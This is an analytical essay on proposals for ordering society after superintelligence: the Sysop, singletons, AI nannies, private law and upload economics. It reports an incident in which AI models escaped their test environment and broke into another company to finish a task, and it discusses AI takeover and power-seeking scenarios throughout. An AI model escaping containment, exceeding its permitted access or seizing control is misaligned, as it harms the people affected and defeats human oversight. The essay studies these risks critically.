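1. Programmers build a Friendly AI, and it becomes far more capable than any human. At this stage Yudkowsky called it the Transition Guide, because its job is to get humanity across the Singularity.
2. It develops nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, by the fastest route it can find.
3. It turns itself into the Sysop, or builds one.
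4. The Sysop spreads microscopic machines over the whole Earth, so that it can act anywhere.
5. It offers every living person a choice. They can become an upload and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System (the world had about six billion people in 2001), stay on Earth, or stay for a while to think about it.
6. From then on it does whatever people ask, including making them superintelligent, unless the request would violate somebody else's rights.

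The second step looked quicker in 2001 than it does now. Yudkowsky thought that a mind able to work out how proteins fold could have nanotechnology in about the time commercial laboratories take to turn a design into DNA and the DNA into protein. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting single protein structures in 2020, but general-purpose nanotechnology did not follow. A superintelligence might still develop it quickly, but it would need much more than the ability to predict how proteins fold, and any delay would give rival projects time to catch up.

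The offer in step five comes after the takeover. People choose between uploading and staying, but nobody asks them whether they want a Sysop.

The Sysop would control what people do to physical objects the way an operating system controls what programs do to memory. A program can't directly overwrite another program's memory. It has to send a request to the operating system, which checks whether the program has permission and either carries out the request or returns an error. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who hated interference could do anything they liked with the matter they owned, and wouldn't notice the Sysop until they tried to turn that matter into a laser aimed at someone else's house. Then they would get an "illegal operation" error. He admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but used it to argue that an all-powerful ruler need not be meddlesome.

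Yudkowsky's examples of forbidden requests are killing someone, using more than your share of the Solar System, and uploading or upgrading a person against their will. The Sysop would also protect minds that people create, so nobody could write a conscious program in order to torture it. Such a government would have little need for courts or prisons, because it would prevent offences instead of punishing them. Yudkowsky's glossary calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". But prevention requires inspection, because the Sysop could not stop someone tormenting a program on a home computer without knowing what every home computer is running.

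A rule against violating other people's rights also leaves many cases undecided. Suppose your share of the Solar System includes part of Saturn's rings, and you want to take them apart while a billion people want to keep looking at them. It isn't obvious whether you would be doing something to those people or only to your own property. Yudkowsky didn't try to settle such cases in advance, because he wanted an AI that understood the reasons for the rules well enough to handle situations its programmers had never considered.

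His main reason for trusting a machine with this much power was that humans tend to abuse power because our ancestors left more descendants when they did so, and an AI has no such ancestry. He concluded that the Transition Guide might as well race to get as much power as it could. He added that this conclusion depended strictly on the claim that power corrupts only humans, and that a Friendly AI would have to examine the question for itself. The evolutionary argument removes one cause of tyranny, but it doesn't cover a machine with the wrong goals, which can do as much harm without wanting power for its own sake.

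### The case against independent polises

The alternative that Yudkowsky took most seriously came from *Diaspora*, a 1997 novel by the Australian writer Greg Egan. By the late thirtieth century, most people are software. They live in polises, self-governing communities of uploads that each run on their own hardware. The polises belong to a loose coalition with no ruler. Some minds live in robot bodies in space. A minority, the fleshers, remain biological on Earth, in their original form or with altered genes. According to Egan's glossary, every citizen of a polis has a few rights that no polis may withhold, including inviolability and a proportional share of the processing power.

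Yudkowsky admired the book but thought Egan hadn't explained why all the polises and the whole of Earth become peaceful once people are free, immortal and rich, when a single aggressor is enough to start a war. The novel also contains no superintelligences. Yudkowsky imagined a version in which each new superintelligent AI founds a polis with its own idea of what is friendly, and made two arguments against it.

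One analogy likens the arrival of new AIs to turning over cards. Most are good, and now and then one is an "evil solipsist" that shuts itself away. But if the cards keep being turned over, the ace of spades eventually comes up, an aggressor that devours everybody who is not already behind the defences of another superintelligence.

Yudkowsky gave no figures, but a simple calculation shows how the risk grows with the number of AIs. If each AI independently has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor is about 10% with ten AIs, 63% with 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and over 99% with 500. Making each AI safer lowers the risk only if the number of AIs doesn't grow to match. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an aggressor, the risk is again about 63% with 10,000 AIs.

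A single guardian is a card from some deck too. Let *q* be the chance that the guardian turns out bad, and *d* the chance that an aggressor, if one appears among many AIs, goes on to ruin everyone else. If each of *n* AIs has a chance *p* of being an aggressor, the guardian is the safer bet when

*q* < *d* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

With 100 AIs at 1% each, the right-hand side is 0.63 × *d*. If the guardian is as reliable as each of the others (*q* = 1%), it is safer as long as an aggressor has more than about a 1.6% chance of winning. If *q* is 20%, that chance would have to be above about 32%. If *q* is above 63%, the guardian is less safe even if an aggressor is certain to win.

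The formula counts a bad guardian and a single aggressor among many AIs as equally bad, which favours the case for a guardian. In Yudkowsky's own story, polises that already have strong defences survive the aggressor, whereas nobody survives a bad Sysop except on its terms. The 63% figure also depends on the AIs failing independently. If they all descend from one design, they may share its flaws, and the chance that at least one of them fails could be close to the chance that a particular one does.

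In the other argument, defence is assumed to be perfect, so a polis can keep out rescuers as well as aggressors. A ruling class inside one polis might then create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and outsiders could not stop it, even if they could see it happening. Yudkowsky called this a hell polis.

Together the arguments pose a dilemma for independent polises. He asked whether attack or defence would win at the limits of technology and answered that "it could go either way". If attack wins, everyone is exposed to the worst AI, and if defence wins, nobody can rescue that AI's victims. A Sysop would avoid both problems because it would already be present everywhere before anyone could build weapons or defences.

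The dilemma leaves out intermediate cases. Suppose a polis can resist any one attacker of its own size but not ninety-nine polises acting together. A coalition could then break into a hell polis, and a lone aggressor could not defeat the coalition. Ordinary policing works much like this, since the police can force their way into any one household and no single burglar can overpower them. The arrangement works only if the coalition is willing to act and does not become an aggressor itself.

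Perfect defence would also keep the Sysop out of any polis that had set up its defences first. The scenario therefore needs the first superintelligence to be friendly and to reach everywhere before the next is ready. That reach would make the Sysop's failure worse, since a Sysop that went bad would turn the whole Solar System into a hell polis.

Yudkowsky allowed that the result might still look like *Diaspora* from the inside, with many communities running their own virtual operating systems, or "Sysop skins", on top of the real one. Each community could have its own laws, but the underlying Sysop would step in if a community allowed the abuse of a conscious mind. He doubted this picture, mainly because it did not seem strange enough to be a real future.

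### Six billion shares

Equal shares create a problem, because uploads can copy themselves. If the Sysop divided everything afresh whenever a new person appeared, anyone could enlarge their family's holding by making copies. After 33 doublings, one person would have become more than eight billion people, who would together own more than half the Solar System.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky therefore proposed dividing the available mass only once, among the people alive at the Singularity, and tracking ownership from then on. New citizens would get their resources from whoever created them. The planets weigh about 2.7 × 10²⁷ kg in total, so a six-billionth of that is about 4 × 10¹⁷ kg, the mass of a rocky asteroid more than 60 kilometres across.

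That is a huge share for one person, but copying uses it up quickly. If each new mind needs 1,000 kg of matter to run on, 48 doublings produce about 280 trillion minds and leave too little matter for a 49th. Someone who doubled their number of copies every hour would reach that limit in two days. Including the Sun, which has about 750 times the mass of all the planets combined, would add only ten doublings. If the matter were divided among the eight billion people alive today, each share would be about a quarter smaller and the limit would still be 48 doublings.

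A fixed share protects everyone else from a person who copies themselves without restraint, but it doesn't protect the copies. Their creator could keep dividing the estate among more copies, and after 80 doublings each would have less than a milligram. Yudkowsky therefore added a second rule that nobody may create a citizen without giving them at least one "Minimum Living Space". He suggested this might be enough computing power to think at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe, or at least until mining probes returned from Alpha Centauri. If the minimum is 1,000 kg, copying has to stop after 48 doublings, while every copy still has enough to live decently.

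The two rules answer the charge that a rich civilisation of uploads must breed itself into poverty, which was all Yudkowsky meant them to do. They do not keep people equal. A child of someone who made few copies might own an asteroid, while a child of someone who made trillions would get only the minimum, through no choice of its own. Yudkowsky also suggested that the rules might be unnecessary if new computing power became available faster than anyone could copy themselves, but that could not last. If nothing travels faster than light, the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and steady doubling eventually overtakes that.

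### A prediction that facts could overturn

Yudkowsky presented the scenario as his opinion of what a Friendly AI would probably decide, and insisted that its programmers should not make that decision for it. His design separates supergoals, which the AI pursues for their own sake, from subgoals, which it pursues only for their expected results. Preventing involuntary suffering might be a supergoal, but having a Sysop is a subgoal. If someone showed that neither aggressors nor hell polises would be a problem, or that a Sysop wouldn't help, he would no longer have his reason for expecting one.

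He treated his opponents' objections in the same way. He listed several, including that nobody can be trusted with so much power, that relying on a single guardian is unsafe, and that the frustration of people who simply hate Sysops might outweigh that of people in hell polises. He wrote that these were all factual statements, and that if they were true, a Friendly AI would set up many independent civilisations instead.

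This is more modest than the scenario's reputation suggests, but it raises the problem of who checks the facts. An AI is the wrong judge of whether it deserves absolute power, because an untrustworthy one would answer in its own favour, even if a trustworthy one might answer correctly. His list also includes the moral objection that it is unacceptable to impose any single underlying rule on everyone, and it is hard to see what observation could settle that.

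Yudkowsky's opponents on the extropians' mailing list wanted evidence before anyone built a superintelligent guardian. The quarrel began in September 2000 over a rival proposal, the EarthWeb, which was to be a worldwide network of people, discussions and betting markets. It took its name from a novel by Marc Stiegler. Alex Future Bokov argued that such a network would be easier to build than an AI and friendly to human goals by definition. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, answered that the world already had enough good ideas. He argued that a guardian must find a plan, invent the technology for it, and ensure that people use the technology only for that plan. He expected an open, scattered network to fail at the third task, whereas a superintelligence could do all three with one set of motives. Two days later he also denied that the EarthWeb would be reliably benevolent,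 since it could be only as friendly as it was smart.

Leitl (2000) replied that he was getting sick of hearing how wonderful the Sysop would be. He demanded to know how anyone could guarantee the behaviour of a mind that repeatedly rewrites itself. He also asked how one ruler could settle disputes between places light-hours apart, and what would happen if parts of the Sysop disagreed. Yudkowsky (2000) declined to offer proofs. He said an engineer can't predict the movement of every molecule in a skyscraper but can still tell a skyscraper from a hut, and that people could likewise aim for the middle of the range of friendly minds. A friendly Sysop that preserved individual rights was the best thing he could try to build, he said, and he was not telling it to create the best of all possible worlds. Samantha Atkins (2000) found none of this fully convincing.

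Leitl's question about distance weakens the case for a single Sysop. Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, so a ruler near the Sun could not respond in time to stop a murder near Neptune. The Sysop would therefore need local parts everywhere, each able to act alone. Yudkowsky expected these parts to agree about goals as surely as they agree about arithmetic. If he was right, a shared design can keep many separate machines peaceful, so independent polises built on that design should be peaceful too. Otherwise, the Sysop's own parts could come into conflict. The remaining advantage of a single Sysop is that it could prevent anyone from adding a machine with a different design.

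### Singletons, stewards and nannies

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave the general name "singleton" to a world order with one highest decision-making agency, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation and the allocation of land. The Sysop would be one example. A world democracy, a world dictatorship, or a moral code that everybody follows and helps to enforce could also be singletons. A world government would not count if independent colonies in space were within reach.

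Bostrom's wider concept of a singleton separates whether there should be one highest authority from whether it should be a machine, two questions that the Sysop Scenario combines. He thought a singleton's main benefit would be solving coordination problems. It could end arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and stop competition from favouring miserable forms of life. A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life and act only as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, much as Yudkowsky hoped.

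Bostrom explained more fully what people would lose under a singleton. When one country adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and their success shows its citizens that something better is possible. A singleton has no neighbours, so none of this can happen. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside itself to reduce the danger, but a bad one would have no reason to. With good enough surveillance and mind control, either kind might last for ever. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands into states and alliances. That trend is weak evidence, since all of those larger units have had rivals.

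The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted the need for some guardian but doubted that Yudkowsky's kind was possible. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) suspected that a goal as specific and complex as human decency would not survive an AI repeatedly rewriting itself. He expected more abstract principles to last longer. He acknowledged that this was an intuition, and experiments on self-modifying systems would have to test it. Even if he was right, a word such as "growth" might survive while its meaning drifted far from what anyone had intended.

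He saw two strong options, which he called AI Buddha and AI Big Brother. The AI Buddha would improve itself without limit and promote happiness, growth and choice together. If two beings' wishes conflicted, it would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth overall. An upload who merely wanted to keep an asteroid could therefore lose it to a mind with better plans for it, a transfer the Sysop would forbid.

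AI Big Brother, or the Singularity Steward, would be somewhat smarter than humans and would try to keep itself and the human condition much as they are. Goertzel tentatively preferred the AI Buddha, but he thought Big Brother would be far easier to engineer because nobody would have to predict what the machine would become. It would have to stop everyone else from building something smarter, and he imagined it scanning brains all over the world for murderous thoughts and even for ideas about self-modifying AI. Under its protection, people might live comfortably in small city-states of their own choosing. It would allow a Singularity only when both it and the vast majority of humanity agreed.

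Seven years later, Goertzel had moved towards the other option. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller and less skilled groups do ever greater damage, and that governments will not keep up. He believed a limited guardian would be much easier to build than a self-improving AI that stays friendly. He called it a nanny because it would delay the Singularity only temporarily, as a nanny looks after children only until they grow up. It would have a worldwide surveillance system, an army of robots and a fixed list of goals. It would end disease and scarcity, avoid any act that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand, and listen to thoughtful people who said it was misreading its instructions. Within 200 years it would have to give up control to a more intelligent AI. The journal version, *Should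 Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that prevents the Singularity for ever.

| Guardian | Does it improve itself? | How long does it rule? | What does it prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Yes, without limit | No fixed term | Acts that violate another person's rights |
| AI Buddha | Yes, without limit | No fixed term | Whatever costs too much happiness, growth and choice |
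| Singularity Steward | Only against an outside threat | Until it and most of humanity agree to move on | Dangerous technology, perhaps even thoughts about it |
| AI nanny | Only slowly | At most 200 years | Technology that threatens its tasks |

Despite its modest name, Goertzel's nanny would be as far above humans as humans are above apes, so people might struggle to correct its mistakes. According to *Nanny AI*, an entry in an online reference work, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at Yudkowsky's institute, argued that programming a safe nanny means solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel's list of goals supports their argument, because the nanny must already understand human values very well to know what a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it. His position on self-modification is easier to defend, because a mind that stays roughly as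 it is gives its makers fewer future versions to worry about. The nanny's fixed term does not remove the hardest problem, because by the end of it somebody must have built an AI that deserves unlimited power, and the nanny must be willing to step aside for it. Goertzel admitted that he had no idea what would happen then.

Torres, who later helped to write the TESCREAL critique, reached a similar conclusion through political theory in 2018. New technologies give small groups the power to cause enormous harm, so some scholars had argued that states should watch their citizens much more closely. Torres objected that those technologies also weaken the state's ability to enforce any law, and concluded that the only plausible way out is a "supersingleton", which a friendly superintelligence would run under a new social contract. It resembles the Sysop, but Torres derived it from the weakness of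 states rather than from rivalry among superintelligences. The argument shows at most that weaker guardians would fail. It does not show that a friendly superintelligence is available, so Torres used it to urge more work on controlling AI.

### From guardian to ban

In 2004 Yudkowsky replaced the Sysop plan with a proposal that an AI should first work out what humanity would want if it knew more. He later stopped expecting anyone to build a Friendly AI in time. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an account of a debate among former members of the extropians' list, he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project because the field has moved to systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

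Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the full case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Companies adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals directly, and the goals that produce this behaviour in training may lead to something quite different elsewhere. Similarly, evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and humans then invented sweeteners that supply none. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have other uses for the matter and energy people live on, so it would not need to hate them to kill them, and nobody would get a second attempt. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* has a shorter version, in which he says that rewarding an AI with a thumbs up does not make it want nice things once it is smarter than its trainers.

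*The Sysop and the Cassandra*, a blogger's recollection of hearing Yudkowsky present the Sysop to an audience of five in about 2001, finds the same absolutism in his early view that one machine must control everything and his later view that any machine will kill everyone. There is some truth in this, but the change also follows from the earlier comparison of risks. In 2001 he thought careful programmers could make *q*, the chance of a bad guardian, small, so one superintelligence was much safer than a hundred. He now thinks a bad outcome is close to certain for any superintelligence that present methods could produce, which makes one about as dangerous as a hundred and means that the only safe choice is to build none. His institute still holds the hope behind the Sysop. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer might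 bring abundance on a scale they could not otherwise reach.

The value of *q* depends on how reliable an AI's motives are, and the OpenAI models that escaped from their test environment in July 2026 provide some evidence about that. They escaped to finish the test they had been set. A goal and too little regard for the limits around it were enough to lead them to break into another company, without any desire for power. Nobody could withdraw a Sysop and try again, as the makers of an ordinary product can. The incident makes a *q* of 1% hard to defend for a guardian built by today's methods, though it falls well short of showing that every superintelligence would kill everyone.

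Yudkowsky wants a treaty that bans building superintelligence, rather than a guardian. Mindplex reports that he would have the United States and China ready to bomb data centres in countries that refuse to comply, and would call the result a success if humanity survived, even if it took a conventional war. Mark Miller, a computer scientist who has spent decades on ways for software agents to cooperate without trusting one another, opposed him in a four-hour debate recorded in 2025 (Foresight Institute, *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*). According to the organisers' description, reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Miller fears a superintelligent singleton more than anything else and thinks that a pause would make one more likely. For example, computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that whoever broke it first would leap far ahead of everyone else. Miller would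 rather spread power among many systems and preserve human institutions as AI develops.

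## Could order exist without a single ruler?

Miller's wish to spread power among many systems goes back to the extropians' early years, when members tried to work out how a society could have law without a highest authority. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) argued that people who plan to remake themselves with powerful technology, and to change society enormously in the process, have a duty to consider what should constrain them. He proposed spontaneous ordering as the constraint, in which order arises from many separate choices without anyone designing the whole, as with prices and languages.

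### From spontaneous order to open society

Spontaneous Order became one of the five Extropian Principles. Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* gives the mnemonic "Best do it so", for Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. By version 2.6 of the text, this last principle included a firm commitment to free markets. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) wrote that society was evolving away from democracy, as well as from feudalism and authoritarianism, towards "a polycentric system of distributed power", or one with many centres. Independent agents would coordinate their plans through prices, which he thought carried more information than any group of experts could gather.

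The principle of Spontaneous Order didn't last. In August 1996 More told the mailing list that governments themselves result from a kind of spontaneous order, and that spontaneous processes can produce things hostile to it. A week later he announced that Self-Ownership would replace the principle, partly because the old name might suggest that extropians liked every spontaneous order, but he then changed that plan too. By October 1998 he had dropped all talk of markets as fundamental. He still thought they usually worked best, but he wanted the principles to allow for a moneyless economy if somebody could make one work. Ten days later More (1998) announced in *Extropian Principles 3.0* that Open Society had replaced Spontaneous Order.

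The new principle favours free speech, experiment, the rule of law and decentralised power. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) also accepts hierarchical communities "so long as individuals are free to leave". The revision dropped a prediction about which institutions would win but kept a test that many could pass. It didn't solve the problem More raised in 1996. If free dealings among people can produce a government, a decentralised order needs some way to stop its strongest members from becoming one.

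### How private law would settle a dispute

The extropians took many of their ideas about institutions from *The Machinery of Freedom* (first published in 1973), in which the economist David Friedman argues for replacing the state with markets. It was one of the ten basic books on their reading list. In Friedman's scheme, people would buy protection from competing agencies, and courts would produce law for profit. In a passage reprinted by the Libertarian Institute, he explains that each pair of agencies would agree in advance which court will hear disputes between their customers.

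Vinge's story "The Ungoverned" (1985), which was on the same reading list, puts such agencies in Kansas in the late twenty-first century. Its hero, Wil Brierson, works for the Michigan State Police, by then a private company trading on a name that customers trust. A smaller firm calls itself Al's Protection Racket. Suppose one of Al's customers accuses a customer of the Michigan company of stealing a tractor. Under Friedman's scheme the case would go roughly as follows:

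1. Al's firm investigates and shows its evidence to the Michigan company.
2. If the Michigan company thinks its customer is innocent, the two firms take the case to the court they agreed on earlier.
3. The court applies its own law and, if it finds against the accused, orders him to return the tractor and pay compensation.
4. The Michigan company makes him comply or stops protecting him. A firm that ignored the ruling would find that other firms no longer trusted its agreements, and a gunfight would cost far more than a tractor.

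Some disagreements are about the law itself. Friedman's example, quoted in Econlib (2008), is a murder case between a protection agency whose customers want capital punishment and one whose customers oppose it. Suppose the opponents would together pay up to $3 million a year to prevent executions, and the supporters would accept $2 million to give them up. If the opponents pay the supporters an amount between those figures, both groups are better off, so the agencies agree on a court that doesn't execute anyone. The payment could be a concession, such as relief from court costs.

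Bargaining can also restrict liberty. Hal Finney pointed out on the extropians' list in 1997 that private law need not produce a libertarian society, because a freedom that most people despise might be too expensive to buy. Suppose 10,000 people value some freedom at $100 a year each, and a million neighbours would each pay $2 to forbid it. The neighbours outbid them by $2 million to $1 million, although each member of the minority cares fifty times as much. A constitution can protect an unpopular right however much opponents would pay to remove it, at least while officials enforce the constitution.

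History shows that law without a central enforcer is possible. Bell's essay *Privately Produced Law*, first published in *Extropy*, cites the Yurok of northern California, the Ifugao of Luzon and medieval Iceland, which was Friedman's favourite example. Iceland's system lasted for more than three centuries. It ended in the 1260s, when the Icelanders submitted to the king of Norway after a few families had acquired most of the chieftaincies and fought one another. The extropians also tried competing legal codes in their own discussion group, with little success according to the *Cyphernomicon*, an FAQ for campaigners for private cryptography. This is weak evidence either way, because a discussion group doesn't have to prevent violent crime.

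Vinge tests his private police by having the Republic of New Mexico, which still has a government, invade Kansas with tanks. The police companies are equipped only for burglars, and the invasion fails largely because a farmer with no police contract owns nuclear weapons. This makes the story an uncomfortable defence of anarchy, because a society in which any farmer may own such weapons depends on none of them being the lone aggressor Yudkowsky worried about.

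Hanson proposed a compromise in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*. People would choose their own law, courts and police, but a central government would enforce anti-trust rules to stop the firms providing these services from colluding in war or tyranny. The same government could handle defence against invasion, which is hard to provide privately. His proposal addresses what went wrong in Iceland, but it also brings back a central authority, which must be strong enough to break up the largest private army.

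Vinge's sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), removes the rough equality of force on which private law depends. It is set some fifty million years after the Singularity, among a few hundred people who missed it because they were in stasis, inside fields that stop time. The rest of humanity has vanished. Those who entered stasis just before the Singularity have much better machines and could easily kill everyone else. When somebody murders one of them, Brierson can investigate only because her equally powerful partner hires and protects him, so his old profession now depends on a patron. Vinge never shows how the vanished posthumans organised their society, so the novel offers no example of private law working after the Singularity.

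### Living off the robots

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected humans to become economically useless and wanted them to vote themselves an income. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, set out the plan, and his book *Robot* developed it. By the middle of this century, in the summary that The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) gives of the book, superhuman minds run automated companies "owned only nominally by people". The scheme in the 1993 essay works like this:

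- Voters tax the companies and pay out the money as pensions. The retirement age falls step by step until it reaches birth.
- Robots never get the vote, so humans keep control of the taxes.
- Every company has corporate law built into its software, including human rights and anti-trust rules, so it has no desire to cheat.
- Law-abiding companies act together to suppress any outlaw, and a company that grows too large must split.
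- A person who wants to grow far beyond human limits gives up their vote, pension and right to live on Earth. In return they get enough money to set up a home in space, where they are free to do as they like.

Raising enough money would be easy, because in an economy a hundred times the size of today's, a 1% tax would pay everyone now alive today's average income. The hard part is making sure that companies much cleverer than the voters still obey the voters' laws. Moravec knew this, and in a 1995 interview held in Elon University's archive of predictions, he called designing the machines and their laws "the most important thing humanity ever does".

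Moravec's own account of the companies shows how people could lose control of them. Competing for customers, the companies would build detailed models of human psychology and manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also voters, so a company that can make them want a product can presumably make them want a lower tax. It could do so without breaking any law unless lawmakers had managed to define manipulation in advance. Moravec also expected small communities to set their own taxes and to lose their companies if they asked for too much. The communities could avoid undercutting one another by agreeing on a common rate, but someone would have to enforce the agreement.

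It is also doubtful that Moravec's order lacks a single ruler. If every company has the same basic law built into it and helps to enforce that law on the others, the law fits Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton. Power on Earth would be spread among many companies, but a mistake in their shared law would affect them all.

### Cheap copies and low wages

Hanson's workers are uploads, so they have interests of their own. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) supposes that scientists learn to scan and simulate a brain before they understand how intelligence works, much as a programmer can move software to a new computer without redesigning it. That order now looks wrong, since highly capable AI has arrived and uploads have not. The economics still matters because it depends mainly on being able to copy a trained worker, and AI systems are at least as easy to copy.

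In Hanson's example, an upload works as a contract lawyer, earning $500 a day and costing $5 a day to run. An investor can lend a new copy the price of its hardware, and the copy can easily repay the loan. More copies follow, and competition among them pushes the wage down to either the cost of running a mind or the lowest wage that some capable upload will accept. Most lawyers may refuse to copy themselves for so little, but one who accepts can supply the whole market unless the law prevents it.

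Hanson described such a world in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. Most workers there are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, and many exist only for a few hours to finish one task. He told The Jim Rutt Show that the economy might double every month, and that a typical upload would run about a thousand times faster than a human. At that speed, a month would feel like more than eighty years to the upload.

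Ordinary humans would lose their wages but could still become rich from investments. If these grew as fast as that economy, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Somebody with no savings could starve in that time. Hanson therefore advised people to diversify their assets early, even by selling shares in their future earnings. If governments had to help the losers, he preferred taxing uploads to banning them. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

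### Why wouldn't the strong take everything?

In Hanson's scenario, humans depend entirely on uploads respecting their property, so he had to explain why uploads would do so. He compared an upload revolt to short people killing all the tall people in one night. Short people could do it, but another group, such as blond people, might be killed next, and some of their best friends are tall. Because violence is more common between groups that live apart, he wanted uploads to live among humans, trade with them and use the same institutions. He also warned against treating uploads as slaves or owned software.

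Hanson later applied the argument to robots. *Prefer Law To Values* compares humans among vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they most need the locals to obey the law. If the robots use the same law among themselves and with us, they can't take our property without weakening the rules that protect their own. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people with very different values.

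*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the opposing argument that a powerful AI would seem to gain from taking a human's property whenever it is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the human could produce with it. As AI becomes more capable, both the cost of theft and the value of human work fall. The post nevertheless reports a partial shift towards Hanson's view. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* had observed that a majority could always agree to rob some small group, such as today's retirees, but usually doesn't.

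Retirees are a comforting example, because workers expect to grow old and have parents who already are. Colonial history offers a more worrying one: in the 1830s the United States drove the Cherokee and other nations off their land while its own citizens' titles stayed secure, because the groups were easy to tell apart. Humans and AIs would be at least as easy to tell apart. Hanson's argument works best if humans and AIs are so entangled, through shared companies, loans and courts, that nobody can rob one group without harming the other.

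Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach a conclusion close to Hanson's through game theory. They argue that under present law humans and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An AI that can't own anything has little to lose by attacking, and humans know this. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI with those rights would lose its future earnings if it went to war. But this incentive for peace is only as large as the gains from trading with humans, so it weakens as human labour loses its value.

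### Would competition leave anything worth having?

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom argued that competition without central control could gradually eliminate everything we value, even if property were secure and no one broke a law. People enjoy play, art and friendship partly because these once helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Among uploads, a mind that works all the time might earn more and make more copies of itself than one that also makes time for these.

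In a bleaker version, uploads replace parts of their own minds with standard modules bought from specialists. Each replacement saves money, and in the end the economy is efficient but perhaps nobody in it is conscious. Vinge had imagined something similar in 1993. He thought the closest thing to a human in a posthuman world might be a component of a much larger mind. Some components would only process signals, while others would be very human but so devoted to a single task that we would put them in a mental hospital.

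A simple example shows how quickly selection might act. Two families of uploads start equally rich. One reinvests everything and doubles its wealth every month. The other spends half its returns on enjoyment and doubles its wealth every two months. After twenty months, the first is about a million times richer than when it started, and the second about a thousand times richer. Competition has cut the second family's share of their joint wealth to about a thousandth without making it poor. It would become poor if the majority seized its property, or if it had to buy something in fixed supply, such as land, whose price rises with everyone else's wealth.

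Hanson accepted much of the objection. He expected selection to favour uploads who give up any pleasure that doesn't earn back its cost, and who see the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Selection wouldn't make them as poor as possible, because careless copying also wastes money, and it would preserve rest that makes workers more productive. He thought such lives could still be worth living. The uploads who spread would be those who value life even when it is hard, and by choosing to copy themselves they would show that they prefer many poor copies to one rich one, as parents accept the expense of children. *The Age of Em* adds that poor uploads need never feel hunger or physical pain, and that pleasant virtual surroundings would cost them little.

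This is a serious reply about welfare. Most people in history were poor by modern standards, and it would be strange to conclude that their lives were worthless. But the uploads' consent is weak evidence that they are free. Hanson expected lenders to look for candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values", and minds selected for their willingness to agree will do so whether or not their lives are good. He also foresaw that if thieves stole one copy of an upload, millions of copies might be tortured into working as slaves. The reply also doesn't cover Bostrom's world of unconscious modules, because that world contains no one whose life could be worth living.

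Bostrom thought that, under certain conditions, the only possible remedy would be a worldwide policy that changes what evolution rewards, for instance by taxing minds that only compete and supporting those that live well. Something like a singleton would have to enforce this policy. Hanson's uploads stay independent, but competition shapes what they become.

### Losing control without a takeover

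"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies this worry to present institutions. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human beings. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Ideas spread only if people want to repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, each institution has less reason to serve people, and the losses reinforce one another. For example, automated companies could use their profits to influence laws and opinion, and friendlier laws would let them automate more. This could happen without any AI rebelling, because each step can be a sensible decision by somebody trying to keep up with a competitor.

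One reply is that humans would still own the companies and elect the governments. If each AI faithfully served its owner, it could warn the owner that they were losing control and suggest a response. This would help a great deal, so the loss of jobs alone doesn't show that humans would lose control. But an owner who insists on understanding every decision may lose business to one who doesn't, even when both would prefer to slow down. Good advice won't remove that pressure unless the owners can also make and enforce an agreement to slow down.

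Another reply is that states already look after many people whose work they don't need. Moravec's favourite examples were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money and foreign labour support the citizens much as robots would. These countries spread their wealth widely, but their rulers depend little on taxing their citizens and give them little political power. Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. Norway, which found oil after its institutions were well established, has stayed a strong democracy. The comparison suggests that people can keep control of a state that doesn't need their work if they have firm control before the money arrives. Norway is only a partial test, however, because it still needs its workers and taxpayers.

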